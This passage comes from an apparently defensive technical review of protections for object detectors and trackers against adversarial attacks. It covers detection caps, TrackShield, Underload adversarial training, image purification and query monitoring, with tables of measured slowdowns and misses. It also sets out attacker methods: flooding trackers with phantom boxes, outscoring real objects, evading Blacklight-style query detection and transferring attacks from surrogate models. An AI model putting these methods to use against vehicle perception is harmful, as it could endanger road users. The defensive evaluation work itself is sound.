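The cap on the number of boxes the detector outputs only partly protects the tracker, because phantom boxes can still build up there, as they did in SlowTrack under a cap of 500 boxes per frame. A cap on candidates before NMS should directly limit the work NMS does, though the survey found no published measurement of NMS time under attack at different caps.

The TrackFlood paper by Gu and colleagues adds a cap between the detector and the tracker that admits only the K highest-scoring detections. Another version divides the image into a grid and admits at most three detections per region, to stop an attack that spreads phantom detections out. The table shows the total slowdown under a universal mask at 8/255 and the share of detections on clean images that each cap would keep.

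| Limit | RT-DETR: slowdown | RT-DETR: kept | YOLO26: slowdown | YOLO26: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08× | 100% | 1.17× | 100% |
| K = 20 | 1.06× | 70% | – | – |
| K = 10 | 1.01× | 42% | 1.10× | 95% |
| K = 5 | – | – | 1.03× | 67% |
| 3 per region | 1.04× | 33% | 1.09× | 88% |

The cap looks like a poor trade-off. With RT-DETR, the operator would lose 58% of the detections to remove most of an 8% slowdown, and the attack at this budget caused no missed deadlines with that tracker anyway. The cap might be worthwhile against the much stronger attack at 32/255, but the group didn't test it there. Some of the discarded detections may have been false, because the paper counts detections without checking them against real objects.

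The grid version kept fewer of RT-DETR's clean detections than K = 10 did and still left a larger slowdown. Phantoms probably filled regions that were empty in the clean images. An attacker who knows the limit could also give the phantoms higher scores than the real objects, so the layer would discard the real ones.

### A fast tracker that sees almost nothing

TrackShield puts its limits inside the tracker. ByteTrack compares tracks with detections in three rounds, and TrackShield caps the number of each in every round, using the 99th percentile of the counts on clean video. In the main test, the caps were 24 tracks by 20 detections, 4 by 19, and 2 by 4, so the tracker could compare at most 480 + 76 + 8 = 564 pairs per frame. When the counts look abnormal, TrackShield also limits new tracks and deletes tracks with at least two of three suspicious features: young age, few recent matches and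 low confidence.

The table combines timings from a Jetson AGX Orin with accuracy from a separate test on the same video sequence. The deadline is 50 ms because the system often exceeded 33 ms even without an attack.

| Condition | Tracking time | Frames over 50 ms | Real boxes missed, of 12,075 | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% | 3,860 | 1,175 |
| Clean, TrackShield | 4.35 ms | 0% | 4,007 | 1,162 |
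| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% | 8,263 | 189,508 |
| Attack, TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 0.7% | 12,047 | 36 |

TrackShield restores the speed, but the tracker then misses 99.8% of the real boxes, compared with 68% without a defence, so the slowdown attack becomes a hiding attack. This happens partly because TrackShield deletes every new track, including real ones, while the alarm lasts. But misses stayed above 95% when Gu and colleagues relaxed that rule, so high-scoring phantoms probably also displace real objects at the caps.

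The group argues that a timely but degraded output gives other parts of the system a chance to react, whereas a stalled tracker leaves a car acting on old information. This is reasonable if the car knows that the output is unreliable, because a car that treated an almost empty output as an empty road would be in more danger than one that noticed a delay. The caps could provide a warning, since they took effect on every attacked frame and on only 11% of clean ones.

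Limits inside the tracker also don't reduce the work done before they apply. Under attack, BoT-SORT with appearance matching took 26.65 seconds per frame without TrackShield and still took 10.94 seconds with it, because it analysed the appearance of every phantom before the limits applied. A limit at the tracker's entrance would prevent that, so the two kinds of limit complement each other.

### Training to fit the processor

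Instead of discarding phantoms, a developer can train the detector to produce fewer of them. A fixed cap is hard to choose, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, point out, because a high one admits phantoms and a low one discards real people in a crowd. Their method, Underload, is a form of adversarial training that stops when the attacked detector produces no more candidates than its processor can handle in time. They model the time for NMS as

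αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_network

Here C is the number of candidates, S is the speed at which the processor compares boxes, and B is the bandwidth between the graphics processor and the main processor. α and β are scaling factors. T is the deadline, and T_network is the time the rest of the detector takes.

Suppose the deadline is 33 ms, the network takes 13 ms, and 10,000 candidates need 20 ms for comparisons and 5 ms for data transfer. The 20 ms left after the network runs is enough for about 8,800 candidates. The solution printed in the paper gives a lower limit when more time is available, so it probably contains a sign error. A faster graphics processor doesn't remove the problem because the data still has to be transferred, which caused most of the delay on desktop hardware.

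Phantoms arise more easily in the background than on real objects, so Underload's training attack initially masks the objects and perturbs only the rest of the image. If the detector still produces too many candidates, Underload shrinks the masks and continues training.

On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. But it lowered the clean mAP of YOLOv5s by 4.4 points on VOC (from 73.3% to 68.9%) and by 16.1 points on the driving dataset BDD (from 50.7% to 34.6%). Two other kinds of adversarial training did slightly worse on BDD, so the loss isn't unique to Underload. Driving scenes are hard to defend because they have small objects and a lot of background, and they are also where a slow detector is most dangerous.

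Cleaning the image takes fewer resources. In the EVADE tests, a purifier built for other attacks restored the number of boxes to normal or near normal under all four latency attacks, and JPEG compression did so in most cases. Random resizing cut NMS time by up to 90% in another study. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the only defences against slowdown that have been tested with attacks adapted to them are 12 simple image filters in a system that sends difficult images to a remote server. The adaptive attacks defeated all 12.

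### What secrecy and query limits can do

Withholding the weights denies an attacker exact gradients, and withholding scores makes a query-based search harder. If a service returns only boxes and labels, an attacker using the rectangle attack can't tell whether a failed attempt lowered the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 or left it unchanged. However, honest users may need those scores, and an attacker can still work with labels alone, only more slowly.

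Neither measure stops an attack prepared on a surrogate. Yin's group trained its own copy of Faster R-CNN and SCEME on different photographs from the target's. Images made on that copy created false objects on the target in 68.1% of attempts, compared with 68.2% with full access, and 96.4% of those passed the context check in both cases. Only the hiding attack became noticeably less effective, with its success rate against the detector falling from 98.6% to 85.3%. These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the design and had similar data. Transfer between different detectors is often much weaker, as earlier sections showed, so it may help to keep the architecture and backbone secret too. Secrecy is hard to maintain in a product on sale, since noRecognition took a detector from a camera's firmware.

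A service can also limit queries. If the limit is 1,000 per user per day, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes 100 days from one account, but EBAD needs only five queries.

Another approach is to look for runs of similar queries, because a query attack submits many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, rounds each image's pixel values, converts overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes called hashes, and stores a selection of them as the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares too many hashes with a stored one, Blacklight flags it. Changing accounts doesn't help the attacker, because Blacklight compares queries from all users.

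*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this defence. The attacker uses some early queries to find out how different two images must be to avoid a match, then adjusts the search to keep its queries that far apart. This often raised the success rate against Blacklight and similar defences from near zero to near 100%.

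Both studies tested image classifiers. Query monitoring might suit a detector that scans uploaded photographs, but it would fail on a fixed camera, where consecutive frames are almost identical even without an attack. It also can't detect an attacker who practises on their own copy of the detector, or a passer-by who makes no queries.

### Practising with the attackers' tools

Anyone can run ART or the code behind TOG and Phantom Sponges on their own detector before an attacker does. A failed test shows that a known attack works, but a passed test shows much less. The attack may have been badly configured, or the defence may block it for a reason that a small change would remove, as happened with AARD's oversized steps.

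Testers can rule out the first explanation by checking that the attack works without the defence. In the TrackShield tests, Gu and colleagues counted a video only if the attack multiplied the number of tracks by at least 1.5 on the undefended system. On one of seven videos, the attack multiplied it by only 1.2, from 42 on the clean video to 50. TrackShield still cut the number to 4, which would have looked like a success although it was far below the clean count. The group left this video out of its averages and reported that the defence may have removed too much.

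A test that uses public code may also cover only part of a published attack. TrackShield used SlowTrack's released code in a mode that raises confidence scores but doesn't shrink boxes or match phantoms to their old tracks. A defence that passes this test might still fail against the full attack.

The tools also give defenders training data, and retraining on new patterns helped the patch finders tested by Zheng and colleagues. Attackers can respond by keeping their patterns private or varying them, and noRecognition does both. Patterns sold on shirts are hard to keep private, because a camera maker can buy a shirt too. A private pattern also stops being private once it appears on camera, if someone notices what the detector missed and saves the footage. Varying the patterns is the better response, but patterns from one generator may share features that a detector can learn from a few dozen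 examples.

Someone has to write the custom attacks used to test a defence, preferably someone who didn't design it. Coding agents may reduce the work of writing these attacks for defenders as well as attackers.

### Settings that trade one weakness for another

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but makes phantoms easier to create, and the effect can be large. Suppose an attack can raise the score of any background candidate by 0.2, and that on a clean image 50 of these candidates score above 0.3 and 2,000 score above 0.05. The attack can then create at most 50 phantoms at a threshold of 0.5, but up to 2,000 at a threshold of 0.25. The TrackFlood paper by Gu and colleagues cites SlowTrack's finding that raising the threshold failed to stop the attack and made the detector miss more real objects.

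An operator therefore has to decide which failure matters most, choose a defence against it, and test that defence against the other two. The table lists the best-supported defence for each category.

| Category | Best-supported defence | Strength of evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect:** missed objects | independent sensor or stored images, with tracking | limited; few direct tests | accepts more false alarms |
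| False objects | context check | good against ordinary attacks, weak against ADC | flags unusual real scenes |
| Slowdown | caps on work entering NMS and the tracker | good for tracker speed, untested for NMS | loses real objects; no adaptive tests |
| **Form:** new for each image | adversarial training with a robust backbone | strong, from direct attacks on the defended model | accuracy under attack stays low |
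| Universal mask | adversarial training that includes masks | moderate; works against the mask used in training | a new mask made for the defended model |
| Physical patch | finding and covering the patch | good in digital tests, mixed in photographs | adaptive and natural-looking patches |
| **Access:** white-box | adversarial training, or certificates within their limits | strong but for narrow conditions | larger perturbations and several patches |
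| Query-based | query limits and similarity monitoring | classifiers only; adaptive attacks succeed | video, and attacks that need few queries |
| No-box | a detector unlike the likely surrogates | moderate; transfer to DINO was weak | better surrogates |
| **Tools:** obtained | testing and retraining with public code | good for the attacks included | broken code and new variants |
| Developed | adaptive tests by independent teams | good at exposing weak defences | passing doesn't prove safety |
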